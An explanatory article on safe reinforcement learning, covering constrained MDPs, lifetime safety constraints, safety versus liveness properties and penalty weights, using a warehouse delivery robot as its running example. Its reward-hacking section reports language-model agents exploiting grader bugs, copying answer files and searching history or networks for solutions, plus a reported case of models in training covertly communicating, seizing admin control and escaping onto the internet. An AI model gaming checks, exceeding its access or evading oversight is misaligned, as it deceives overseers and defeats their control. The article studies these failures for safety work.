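# Safety constraints for learning agents that must hold over their whole operational lifetime

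## Learning agents, costs and what a lifetime requirement asks

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn it a high score. Engineers use it for robots, vehicles and industrial processes when nobody has a model of the system accurate enough to design a controller by hand. The program and any machine it controls are together called the agent. An agent that learns by trial and error will sometimes try something harmful, and safe reinforcement learning studies how to prevent this. Its standard tool is the safety constraint, a limit on harm that the agent must stay within while it pursues its score. Most methods assume that the agent's surroundings stay as they were when the designers wrote the constraint. This is a poor assumption for an agent that operates for years, which must satisfy its constraint from its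 first action to its last, even while it is still learning and after its surroundings have changed.

One example is a delivery robot in a warehouse where people also work. It earns reward for deliveries and must never strike a person. It moves at up to 2 metres per second, brakes at 1 metre per second squared, and chooses an action ten times a second. From full speed it needs two seconds and two metres to stop, and it makes twenty decisions in that time. It works 4,000 hours a year for ten years, or 40,000 hours in total, and makes about 1.44 billion decisions.

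### States, actions and reward

The standard model of such an agent is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each decision the agent is in a state $s$, which for the robot includes its position, speed and load, and the positions of people nearby. It takes an action $a$, such as accelerating, braking or turning. The transition probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the chance that the next state will be $s'$. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, so the state has to include anything from the past that matters. After each action the agent receives a number called the reward, $r(s,a)$, which might be 1 when the robot drops a parcel at the right bay and 0 otherwise. The agent's policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability that it picks each action in each state. Learning means changing the policy to collect more reward.

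"More" needs a definition, since rewards arrive at different times. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, use the common one, the expected discounted sum

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big(\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\Big).$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over everything that can happen when the agent follows $\pi$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. A value below 1 keeps the infinite sum finite and makes early reward count for more than late reward. How much more depends on how often the agent decides. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025) suggests $\gamma = 0.99$ for a package-delivery agent whose only reward comes at the end of the trip. For a robot that decides ten times a second, this gives a delivery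 ten seconds away 37 per cent of the weight of an immediate one, and a delivery a minute away about a quarter of one per cent. The warehouse robot would need a $\gamma$ much closer to 1.

Teaching slides from UT Austin quote a maxim that designers use the reward to tell the robot what to achieve, not how to achieve it. A robot that brushes past a packer's elbow therefore receives as much reward as one that takes an equally long route around the packer. If the reward also leaves out part of what the robot should achieve, the robot may collect plenty of reward without doing anything that anyone wanted, which researchers call reward hacking.

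Training usually proceeds in episodes, runs of finite length after which the environment resets to a starting state. Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, give mazes and tic-tac-toe as tasks that divide naturally into episodes. Process control is a continuing task, in which the agent learns over a single uninterrupted lifetime. The warehouse robot may well train first in a simulator, where it can start again each time it hits a simulated person, and then continue learning on the warehouse floor, where nobody can reset the environment.

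Kazemi and colleagues argue that discounting suits continuing tasks badly, because it favours the short term, and because pushing $\gamma$ towards 1 makes learning slow and often unstable. They prefer the long-run average reward per step,

$$\liminf_{N\to\infty} \frac{1}{N}\, \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big(\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} r(s_t,a_t)\Big),$$

which gives no preference to the first hour over the ten-thousandth. The price is an assumption. Average-reward algorithms typically come with a guarantee only if the agent can get from any state to any other under some policy. An injury breaks that assumption, since no action of the robot leads back to the state in which the person was unhurt.

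### Cost and budget

A reward for deliveries carries no information about people, so safe reinforcement learning adds a second number. The cost $c(s,a)$ records harm or closeness to harm, and the designers keep it apart from the reward. The constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which Eitan Altman set out in a book of 1999, is the problem

$$\max_\pi\; J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big(\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, c(s_t,a_t)\Big) \le d,$$

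where $d$ is the budget. There may be several costs, each with a budget of its own. A policy that meets every budget is feasible, and the agent looks for the feasible policy with the highest reward.

The designers' choice of what to count as cost matters a great deal. For the warehouse, they might assign a cost of 1 whenever the robot touches a moving or standing person and set the budget at zero. This measures the harm directly, but the learner gets no signal from it until the robot has hit someone. They might instead assign a cost of 1 to every decision at which the robot passes within a metre of a person at speed, with a budget above zero because some close passes are hard to avoid. This gives the learner a frequent signal, but close passes are only a proxy for the harm the designers want to prevent.

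At least one policy must satisfy all the budgets. Kushwaha and colleagues assume that such a policy exists, but Dargasz describes a case where it may not. In the thesis, a delivery agent has to cross a narrow bridge, where a collision can push a person into the river, and anyone who falls in drowns unless the agent rescues them. If the budgets for pushing and drowning are both zero, the agent may have no permitted action when a person on the bridge blocks its way to someone in the water. To solve this, Dargasz keeps the pushing budget at zero and allows a small positive budget for drowning, which amounts to ranking the two harms.

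When there are few states and actions and the transition probabilities are known, the problem can be solved exactly. Let $x(s,a)$ be the expected discounted number of times the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. Total reward is then $\sum x(s,a)\,r(s,a)$ and total cost is $\sum x(s,a)\,c(s,a)$. Both are linear in $x$, and so is the condition that visits to each state must equal the visits that start there plus those that arrive by transition. The problem is therefore a linear program, which standard software can solve.

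The best policy may have to choose at random. Suppose the robot incurs an expected cost of 3 if it always takes the short route through the packing area and 0 if it always goes around, and the budget is 1. The best policy takes the short route at random on about a third of its trips. This uses the whole budget, because the objective doesn't reward staying under it.

The budget also applies to an average over all possible runs, so a feasible policy can still cause a great deal of harm in a particular run. Partly for this reason, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, judge CMDPs "often inappropriate in highly safety-critical domains".

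### What a lifetime adds

Continual reinforcement learning is reinforcement learning under changing conditions. Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues, in *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning*, give "lifelong" and "non-stationary" as other names for it. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning Methods for Nonstationary Environments*, surveys methods that try to make it safe and names two ways its safety requirement differs from the ordinary one. First, the system should remain safe after deployment for the agent's whole lifetime, including while it adjusts to new conditions. Second, designers often do not know which constraints later conditions will require, and can usually write constraints only for the initial conditions.

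The survey's example is a self-driving car with a speed limit of 40 miles per hour, which its designers chose to fit the test environment. That limit can be dangerous on a highway with faster traffic, and it is far too high off the road. The warehouse robot can have the same problem. Suppose its designers require two clear metres ahead of it at full speed, which is exactly its stopping distance, and then cardboard dust on the floor halves its braking force. The robot now needs four metres to stop, so it can obey the constraint and still run into someone.

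Tomashevskiy models the lifetime as a sequence of periods, each an ordinary MDP with stable conditions, whose number, length and order nobody knows in advance. The agent maximises reward over all of them, subject to some fixed constraints, some that vary with a context variable describing present conditions, and an upper bound on its adjustment time. The bound on adjustment time is sensible but weaker than the requirement as stated in words. A robot that needs ten minutes to adjust to a dusty floor makes 6,000 decisions in that time, and it could meet the bound yet still hit a person in the second minute. The survey suggests, among other things, capping the number of violations during the adjustment period. This could work for violations such as passing too close to a person, but the only acceptable cap for striking one is zero.

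Memory matters too. Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, use the example of a Mars rover whose parts wear out and whose terrain varies, and which should not have to relearn how to handle ground it has crossed before. They give every set of conditions $\kappa$ its own cost and budget, and require of the current policy that

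$$J_c^{(\kappa)}(\pi) \le d^{(\kappa)} \quad \text{for the present conditions and for all those already met.}$$

Under this definition, a warehouse robot that has adapted to a quiet January must still have a policy that is safe in the crowds it met in December. The definition does not cover crowds the robot has not yet encountered, and Coursey and colleagues keep the costs down only on average.

Hard constraints, which the agent may never break, are difficult to set because they depend on knowing which states and actions will be safe for the whole lifetime. Tomashevskiy points out that these can change when the environment does. All but two of the methods in the survey offer only soft guarantees, which tolerate some violation. Tomashevskiy's later paper, *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026), starts from the question of how designers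 can write a constraint now for an environment that may change later.

### Safety properties and liveness properties

"Never strike a person" is a demand on the whole course of the robot's life, and computer science has an exact account of such demands. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treat the execution of a program as an infinite sequence of states, and a property as a set of such sequences, namely the acceptable ones. A safety property forbids some "bad thing". Formally, $P$ is a safety property if every execution $\sigma$ outside $P$ has a finite opening stretch $\sigma_i$ that no continuation $\beta$ can bring back into $P$:

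$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i\; \forall \beta:\; \sigma_i\beta \notin P.$$

A violation happens at an identifiable moment and cannot be undone. The robot's log up to the moment of contact is enough to establish the failure, however many years the robot operates safely afterwards.

A liveness property requires that some "good thing" eventually happens. Formally, $P$ is a liveness property if every finite stretch $\alpha$ has some continuation $\beta$ with $\alpha\beta \in P$. "Every parcel eventually arrives" is a liveness property, because a parcel that is a month late might still turn up. "Every parcel arrives within the hour" is a safety property, because a missed deadline cannot be undone. The same distinction applies to Dargasz's river example. If people in the water soon drown, the duty to rescue them in time is a safety property, because failure happens by a definite time.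 If they can float forever but cannot climb out, the duty to fetch them is a liveness property, and safety constraints alone cannot enforce it.

Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. *Automated Synthesis of Controllers for Search and Rescue from Temporal Logic Specifications* (2013) describes how, in automatic controller design, a system can satisfy a specification that lacks the liveness half by staying in its initial state. For example, a delivery robot can satisfy a rule against hitting people by never leaving its charging bay. In reinforcement learning, a reward for deliveries takes the place of the liveness half, but it only encourages the robot to make deliveries and doesn't guarantee that it will.

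The distinction between safety and liveness properties also limits what anyone can check on a running machine. According to *Reactive Safety* (2011), a runtime monitor can check safety properties, but no finite observation can establish that a liveness property has failed. Even for safety properties, the monitor can only catch violations, not rule them out. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) pairs safety properties with their complements, which a finite observation can confirm. For example, one collision confirms that a robot strikes people, but nine years without a collision do not confirm that it never will.

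Some safety rules depend on history. For example, a robot may be required to stay still after someone presses its stop button until a supervisor releases it. The robot's position and speed do not show whether the button was pressed earlier, so they are not enough to determine whether moving breaks the rule. Goodall and Belardinelli handle such rules with a finite automaton, which moves between states as events occur, in this case "free", "stopped" and "violated". They add the automaton's state to the robot's state, so the combined state contains all the history the rule needs. The probability of breaking the rule is then the probability of ever reaching a combined state labelled "unsafe".

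A CMDP constraint differs from a safety property because it limits an average over all the lifetimes the robot might have. No single lifetime can therefore show that the constraint has been violated, however badly that lifetime goes. The two coincide in one case. If the cost is 1 when the robot strikes a person and 0 otherwise, an expected cost of zero means that, with probability one, the robot never strikes anybody.

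### Where designers can put safety

Designers can put safety in the reward, in a constraint on learning, or in a separate component, and Dargasz works through all three for a delivery agent on a bridge. In the reward version, the agent earns 1 for a delivery and loses 1 for pushing a person into the water, so before discounting, one delivery offsets one push. In the constraint version, a constrained Markov decision process, pushing a person has a cost of 1 and the agent must learn a policy that stays within a budget of zero. The separate component is a safety filter, which checks each action the agent proposes and replaces unsafe ones. A monitor is simpler and only raises an alarm or stops the agent. Goodall and Belardinelli distinguish methods in which safe behaviour is an outcome of learning from those in which an external mechanism enforces it. Reward penalties and constraints both rely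 on learning, so an agent that has not finished learning may not yet be safe. A filter can work from the first action if its builders knew enough about the robot, the floor and the people to tell which actions are unsafe.

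## How a misspecified reward makes an agent unsafe

The warehouse robot earns a reward of 1 whenever it drops a parcel at the right bay. Its designers also want each parcel to arrive only once, undamaged and on time, with nobody hurt along the way. They reward the drop because a sensor in the bay can count drops, and the rest is hard to measure. Researchers use the term "proxy" for a reward that stands in for what the designers want, and "reward misspecification" for the gap between the two.

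At first the gap does no damage. In trials the robot fetches a parcel, carries it to the bay and puts it down, so every drop is a delivery. A designer who watched a hundred such trips would conclude that more reward means better work. But learning changes the policy in whatever way raises the reward, and may eventually produce behaviour that nobody saw in the trials.

Suppose the robot repeatedly drops the same parcel in the bay and picks it up again, once every five seconds. This earns a reward of 720 an hour, while delivering a new parcel every minute earns 60. The learning algorithm optimizes only the reward, so once the robot has found this behavior by chance, training makes it more frequent until the robot does little else and parcels stop arriving. This is called reward hacking.

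The robot can also hurt people while it continues to make deliveries. Suppose a trip takes 60 seconds through the packing area and 75 seconds around it. The short route earns a reward of 60 an hour and the long route 48. A robot that goes around the packers makes twelve fewer deliveries an hour and earns no reward for avoiding them. If it knocks someone over and drives on, it loses only the few seconds that the collision took. A penalty for collisions would make the harm reduce the robot's reward, though the designers would have to guess how large the penalty should be.

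### When a proxy is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the problem. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the expected discounted sum of the true reward under policy $\pi$, and $J_2(\pi)$ the same sum for the proxy. The two rewards are hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies $\Pi$, if $\Pi$ contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

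$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

Switching from $\pi'$ to $\pi$ then raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. If $\Pi$ contains no such pair, the rewards are unhackable, and a policy change within $\Pi$ that raises the proxy can never lower the true reward.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where the true reward is 1 for each clean room. A proxy that gives a reward of 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and none for the kitchen is unhackable. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. Roughly, designers can safely leave out details that together don't outweigh any single detail they include.

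This robot either cleans or doesn't clean each of three rooms, so it has only eight policies. The result is much more restrictive when policies may choose at random. Skalse and colleagues prove that only two kinds of proxy are unhackable over the set of all stationary policies, whose choices depend only on the present state. One is a trivial proxy, which gives every policy the same score, and the other ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does.

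The proof, like the linear program for CMDPs, relies on total reward being linear in the visit counts $x(s,a)$. Two linear functions that rank policies differently slope in different directions, so from any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability, some small change in behaviour raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. For example, the true reward might be the number of deliveries minus 1,000 for each person struck, while the proxy counts only deliveries. Sending a few more trips through the packing area raises the proxy, but it lowers the true reward if it causes more than one extra strike per thousand extra deliveries.

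Considering only policies that do well on the proxy doesn't help, because the theorem still holds for the set of all policies within any fixed distance of the best proxy score. It also holds for nearly deterministic policies. Non-trivial unhackable proxies that differ from the true reward are guaranteed to exist only when the set of policies is finite.

The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the present state and action. Its definition of hackability is also strict. A single misranked pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, however small the loss and however unlikely training is to find it. A proxy counts as hackable even if its only fault is undervaluing an excellent behaviour that the agent would never have discovered. Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition is arguably too strict, and that hackability "is far from a guarantee of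 hacking". The theorem therefore shows that a careful but incomplete reward almost never rules out hacking, but not how often hacking happens or how much harm it does.

A less strict definition comes from Laidlaw and colleagues (2024), and *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates it. It starts from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated. The proxy is hackable if the policy $\pi^*_2$ that maximises it does worse than the reference policy on the true reward:

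$$J_1(\pi^*_2) < J_1(\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

For the warehouse, the reference could be the policy that the designers approved after the trials. Applying the definition then means checking whether further optimisation would leave the warehouse worse off than on the day of approval, which is closer to what an operator wants to know.

### Boats, traffic and sudden shifts

In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described the best-known early case, an agent they trained to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Players are supposed to finish the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle forever and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 per cent more than human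 players.

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied the problem systematically by writing nine flawed proxy rewards for four simulated environments: road traffic with some self-driving cars, a city's response to COVID-19, insulin dosing for a diabetic patient, and the Atari game Riverraid. Some proxies gave the right goals the wrong weights, such as too small a penalty for changing lanes. Others measured a goal by the wrong quantity, such as average speed instead of commuting time. One measured speed over too small an area, only near where a side road joins the highway.

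Pan and colleagues trained agents on each of nine proxy rewards and scored them on the true reward. The neural networks they used varied in size by a factor of a hundred to ten thousand, depending on the environment. Five of the nine proxies led to a fall in true reward. In four of those five, the agent's behaviour changed abruptly at a certain network size, a change they call a phase transition.

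The clearest example is the proxy that rewarded average speed. Agents with small networks merged onto the highway and slowed the other cars slightly, but agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp and never merged. This raised the average speed because far more cars were on the highway than on the ramp, but it also made the average commute much longer.

In most cases the proxy and the true reward were strongly and positively correlated, even in agents that had learned to hack, so a designer who checked the correlation would have found little wrong. Pan and colleagues also tested whether a program could spot the bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. Each of their detectors did little better than guessing on at least one task. Because reward hacking can appear abruptly, years of steady improvement in a long-lived agent don't show that the next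 improvement will be harmless.

### Reward hacking in language models

The largest body of recent evidence comes from language models that work as agents. The model is the policy, the state is the text and computer output it has received so far, and its actions include running commands. Developers often train such models on programming tasks and reward them for passing a set of tests, as a proxy for writing code that works.

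METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that models from several developers exploited bugs in its scoring code to get impossibly high scores. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that the models could tell that users did not want this and disavowed cheating when asked. Instructions helped little. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reproduces METR's figures for one comparison of prompts. The model hacked 80 per cent of the time with the original prompt, 80 per cent when "Please do not cheat" was added, and 95 per cent when it was asked to use only methods that the task's designer likely intended.

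*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured how often models take a shortcut when an honest solution is available. Thaman gave 13 models from 2024 and 2025 a series of multi-step jobs on an isolated computer, such as analysing logs or speeding up a program, and recorded every command. In one job, the model had to extract certain identifiers from a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight steps. OpenAI's o3 found a grader's file that already contained the answers and copied them in two steps.

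Hacking rates ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 11.8 per cent for o3 and 13.9 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Models that showed their reasoning explicitly justified 72 per cent of their hacks, usually on the grounds that the shortcut was efficient. Thaman then made the tasks harder to exploit, mainly by protecting the grader's files and checking outputs more strictly. The average hacking rate fell from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent, and the models completed as many tasks as before.

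Newer models still look for shortcuts when none exist. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave eight recent Chinese models and Claude Opus 4.8 twenty difficult repair tasks from three large open-source projects, three times each. Gui had removed the later versions of the code that contained the repairs, cut off the network and restricted the models to reading files. Nearly all the Chinese models still tried to find the answer, and there were attempts on all but two of the twenty tasks. In one run, a DeepSeek model reasoned that it was probably taking a benchmark and that the repair might still be in the project's history. It searched the history, tried the network and scanned the disk before using its own solution.

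Gui believes that the models learned this in training environments that leaked answers. That is plausible, but Gui observed only the finished models. Claude Opus 4.8 made no such attempts in Gui's tests, but Rogero reports a different result for the same model at its "Max" setting. The software company Cursor had another model review 731 of Opus 4.8's attempts at a public benchmark, and the reviewer judged that 63 per cent of the successful ones had retrieved a known solution. The test conditions differed, since Gui had sealed off the answers, while Cursor counted answers that the model retrieved.

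*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), which tested models on 21 games with planted loopholes, found that a model's tendency to hack in one setting did not predict its behaviour in another. For a similar reason, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, warns against combining different sorts of reward hacking into a single rate. A low hacking rate on one test is therefore weak evidence of how an agent will behave in its job.

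Several results suggest that reinforcement learning contributes to reward hacking. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share an architecture and initial training, but R1-Zero was then trained with reinforcement learning, while V3 learned mainly by imitating examples. In Thaman's tests, V3 hacked 0.6 per cent of the time and R1-Zero 13.9 per cent. The two training procedures differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

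*Countdown-Code* (2026) comes closer by testing the same models at successive stages of training. After training on a number puzzle whose scoring could be exploited, the small model Qwen3-8B also exploited the scoring of programming problems from a different test. Its hacking rate on those problems was 3 per cent after learning from examples and 17 per cent after reinforcement learning. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the rate rose from 4 per cent before this training to 41 per cent after it.

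Learning to hack a reward may make an agent unsafe in other ways. Rogero cites an Anthropic study from November 2025 in which models that learned to hack their reward also became much more likely to deceive, disrupt monitors and sabotage safety research. Most of this evidence concerns programming, and it doesn't measure how often robots hack their rewards. But it does show that highly capable agents still hack their rewards, including some that can say what their users wanted.

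### Why a long life makes it worse

A deployed agent keeps any reward hacks it has already learned, and if it is still learning, it also continues to search for new ones. Suppose the warehouse robot has a one in ten million chance, at each decision, of discovering that it can drop the same parcel twice. In a 40-hour trial it makes 1.44 million decisions and has about a 13 per cent chance of finding the trick, so the trial will probably not reveal the problem. Over its 1.44 billion lifetime decisions, it would be expected to find the trick 144 times by chance alone. A few of these are enough for the robot to learn the trick, because each success makes the next more likely.

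Longer training did uncover hacks in several of the systems described above. One of Pan and colleagues' proxies for Riverraid gave too little weight to smooth flying. This proxy did no harm as the networks grew, but when they trained an agent on it for longer, the true reward rose for a while and then fell. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), on a programming model from the Chinese company Alibaba, says that the developers knew agents could look up the correct repair in a project's later history, but that many new ways of hacking emerged in the later stages of reinforcement learning. Because the developers were still looking for hacks, they were able to improve their blocking software, and a manual inspection then found that hacking had effectively disappeared.

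Rogero describes a case in which models that OpenAI was training exploited one of the company's internal software systems for more than two months in 2026. The models first used the system to pass messages to one another and later gained administrator control of it. OpenAI did not notice until early July, when the system crashed. The company then revoked the models' access, repaired the flaws and continued training. Within days the models had found another way to communicate through the same system, and soon afterwards they broke out onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and benchmarks.

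A proxy can also become hackable when conditions change, even if the agent has learned nothing new. Suppose the warehouse robot has only two policies, the short route and the long route, and the packing area is empty when the designers test it. The short route is then better on both the proxy and the true reward, so the proxy is unhackable. A year later, packers move in. The robot still gets more proxy reward on the short route, but the long route now has the higher true reward, so the proxy is hackable. Skalse and colleagues define hackability relative to an environment, so a proxy that is unhackable in one environment may be hackable in another.

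Conditions that make honest work harder also make hacking more attractive. If dust on the floor doubles the time each trip takes, honest deliveries fall from 60 an hour to 30, while dropping the same parcel repeatedly still earns 720. Thaman's results fit this pattern. Thaman made a harder version of each task, with more data, tighter limits and stricter checks, but left the same shortcuts available. The median honest solution then took 23 steps instead of 12, and all 13 models hacked more often. The rate rose from 11.8 to 19.6 per cent for o3 and from zero to 1.8 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, although a rise that small in a single model could be chance. A trial under easy conditions can therefore make an agent look more trustworthy than it will be when conditions get harder.

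### What a safety constraint leaves open

A constraint deals with part of this problem. If the warehouse robot's budget for striking people is zero, it may not use the packing area in any way that risks a strike, however many deliveries it loses. The designers can add this constraint without first repairing the reward, but they must specify the harm correctly, because people also write the cost function and it can have gaps too.

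But a robot that spends ten years dropping one parcel in one bay never strikes anybody, so its cost is always zero and it satisfies the constraint. The car that Pan and colleagues' agent parked on the ramp would likewise satisfy any rule against collisions. Whether such behaviour is dangerous depends on which harms the costs leave out. If the parcels contain medicines, the robot can do a great deal of harm without ever touching a person.

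The theorem about hackable proxies also applies to the policies that a constraint permits. Suppose some policy keeps expected cost strictly below the budget. Small enough changes to that policy also stay within the budget, so the permitted policies include a whole region of similar ones, which is the only condition the theorem requires. A constraint can remove the most harmful hacks, but the proxy is still hackable among the permitted policies unless it is trivial there or ranks them exactly as the true reward does.

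Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, makes the same argument, that an agent can satisfy all its safety constraints and still hack its reward, and proposes a method to use alongside them. The agent gives less weight to rewards that look unreliable. (This is separate from the discount factor $\gamma$.) It keeps five separate estimates of how much reward each action will eventually bring, and several annotators also rate the reward. The agent then prefers the action with the highest score

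$$\frac{\mu}{1+\lambda(\alpha\,\sigma_m+\beta\,\sigma_h)},$$

where $\mu$ is the average of the five estimates, $\sigma_m$ measures how much they disagree, and $\sigma_h$ measures how much the annotators disagree. Singha sets $\lambda = 2$ and $\alpha = \beta = 0.5$. If the five estimates agree and the annotators' disagreement is 1, the action's score is halved.

The main test used a ten-by-ten grid with a goal worth 10 and three trap squares. Each visit to a trap gave the agent a reward of 4, although the true objective penalised it. Over the last 100 episodes of training, a standard learning algorithm visited traps about 4,290 times. Episodes lasted at most 80 steps, so it spent more than half its time collecting the false reward, much like the boat in the lagoon. Constrained Policy Optimization, a well-known algorithm for constrained problems, made about 4,301 visits. Singha's method made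 274, which is 93.6 per cent fewer than the standard algorithm.

On a smaller grid, Singha removed parts of the method to see which mattered. The standard learner made about 16 trap visits, and an agent that measured both kinds of disagreement without acting on them made 13.5. Acting only on the disagreement among the estimates reduced the visits to 4, and acting on both kinds reduced them to close to zero.

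These results are weaker support for the argument than they look. Singha gives the constrained algorithm a cost limit of 0.5 but doesn't say what the cost counted, so the experiment doesn't show an agent meeting a sensible constraint while hacking its reward. Singha also simulated the annotators and made one of them much noisier at the traps than elsewhere, which built in the warning signal the method relies on. On the smaller grid, the agent's true return settled at about −4.0. With a penalty of 0.1 per step and a limit of 40 steps, an agent would get that return by wandering until time ran out, which suggests that the agent avoided the traps but didn't reach the goal.

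The method also assumes that a reward is more doubtful where the estimates or the annotators disagree, but people often make the same mistake. If every annotator mistakes a parcel dropped in the bay for a delivery, and the robot has dropped the same parcel often enough for its five estimates to converge, both measures of disagreement are close to zero and the robot gets almost full credit for each drop.

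## Why safety is stated as a constraint and not as a penalty

The warehouse robot's designers could do without constraints and subtract a penalty for harm from the reward instead. The robot would then maximise

$$J(\pi) - \lambda\, J_c(\pi),$$

where the weight $\lambda$ is the amount of reward that the robot loses for each unit of cost. This is an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem that any standard algorithm can work on, and many engineers handle safety this way. But they have to choose $\lambda$ before they know how the robot will respond to it.

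*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) argues for constraints on two grounds. First, designers may know how much harm they will accept, but no formula converts that limit into a penalty weight they can check before training. If the weight is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. Second, a fixed weight doesn't account for harm during training, so even an agent that ends up with a safe policy may do a lot of harm while learning it.

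### Why the right weight is hard to find

Suppose the robot chooses between two routes on each trip. Route A goes through the packing area and earns a reward of 10, with an expected cost of 1 for close passes. Route B goes around it and earns 6, with a cost of 0. The budget allows an expected cost of 0.5 per trip. If the robot takes route A on a share $q$ of its trips, its average reward is $6 + 4q$ and its average cost is $q$. The budget therefore limits $q$ to 0.5, and the robot does best by splitting its trips evenly between the routes, for an average reward of 8.

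With a penalty, the robot maximises $6 + (4-\lambda)\,q$, and no weight $\lambda$ makes the even mix, which the designers want, the only best policy. If $\lambda$ is below 4, the robot always takes route A and incurs twice the permitted cost. If $\lambda$ is above 4, it always takes route B and gives up 2 units of reward that it could have earned within the budget. At exactly 4, every mix scores 6, so the even mix scores no better than always taking route A.

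The critical value of 4 is the extra reward on route A divided by the extra cost, so it also doesn't depend on how much harm the designers will accept. Suppose the designers choose route B and set the weight at 5. A year later, the company raises the reward for route A to 12. The critical value is now 6, and a robot that is still learning will move into the packing area, although nobody has changed the penalty. A budget of 0.5 would still permit the same number of close passes as before.

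Experiments show the same sensitivity to the penalty weight. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated four-legged robot to run in a wide circle while staying inside a narrower safe area. With a penalty weight of 1, the robot earned plenty of reward but left the safe area very often, while with a weight of 5 it rarely left but never learned to earn any reward.

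A penalty weight that suits one robot may not suit another. Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, tried to keep the average motor torque of six simulated robots below 25 per cent. A weight of 0.1 worked well for one four-legged robot, which averaged 16.6 per cent and kept about three quarters of its unpenalised reward. With the same weight, a swimming robot averaged 32.8 per cent, while a running robot stayed within the limit but earned a reward of −0.4, compared with 2,989.5 without a penalty. In *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the largest weight that left the agent with more than 75 per cent of its unpenalised reward also varied, from 1 in one environment to 10 in two others and 30 in the remaining two.

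Finding penalty weights that work gets harder with each additional kind of harm. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, trained a video-game character to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90 per cent of the time, staying off lava 99 per cent of the time and avoiding running out of energy 99 per cent of the time. They tried seven penalty weights for each requirement. With the marker requirement alone, many of the seven runs gave a good policy. With two requirements, 2 of the 49 combinations did, and with all three, none of the 343 did. A finer search might have found a suitable combination, but even on this coarse grid, each added requirement multiplies the number of training runs by seven.

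Ray and colleagues also give a more general reason for keeping reward and cost separate. They divide what designers want into "do"s, which belong in the reward, and "don't"s, which belong in the constraints. The don'ts often stay the same when the job changes. A reward for assembling one product may be useless for another, but a cost for striking people applies whatever the robot is building. Also, a system is usually safe enough at some point, and reducing the cost further brings no useful gain. A budget marks that point, whereas under a penalty the agent keeps trading reward for lower cost all the way to zero.

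### The Lagrangian method

The most common way to solve a constrained problem still uses a penalty, but the learning algorithm adjusts the weight as it goes. The weight is then called a Lagrange multiplier, and the problem becomes

$$\max_\pi\, \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; J(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big).$$

If a policy exceeds the budget $d$, a larger $\lambda$ can push this expression down without limit, so such a policy cannot be the answer. If the policy is within the budget, the lowest value comes from $\lambda = 0$ or from a cost exactly at the limit, and either way the expression equals the plain reward. The algorithm alternates between two steps. It improves the policy for the current $\lambda$, and then it updates

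$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\big(0,\; \lambda_k + \eta\,(J_c(\pi_k) - d)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. The multiplier rises when the cost is over budget and falls when it is under. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it "a learned price of constraint violation".

In the two-route example, let $\lambda$ start at 0 and let $\eta$ be 1. The robot takes route A, goes over budget by 0.5, and $\lambda$ rises to 0.5. It keeps taking route A, and after eight rounds $\lambda$ has reached 4. If ties go to route A, the robot takes it again in the ninth round and $\lambda$ rises to 4.5. The robot then switches to route B, and $\lambda$ falls back to 4. From then on the robot alternates between the routes, with an average reward of 8 and an average cost of 0.5, as the designers wanted.

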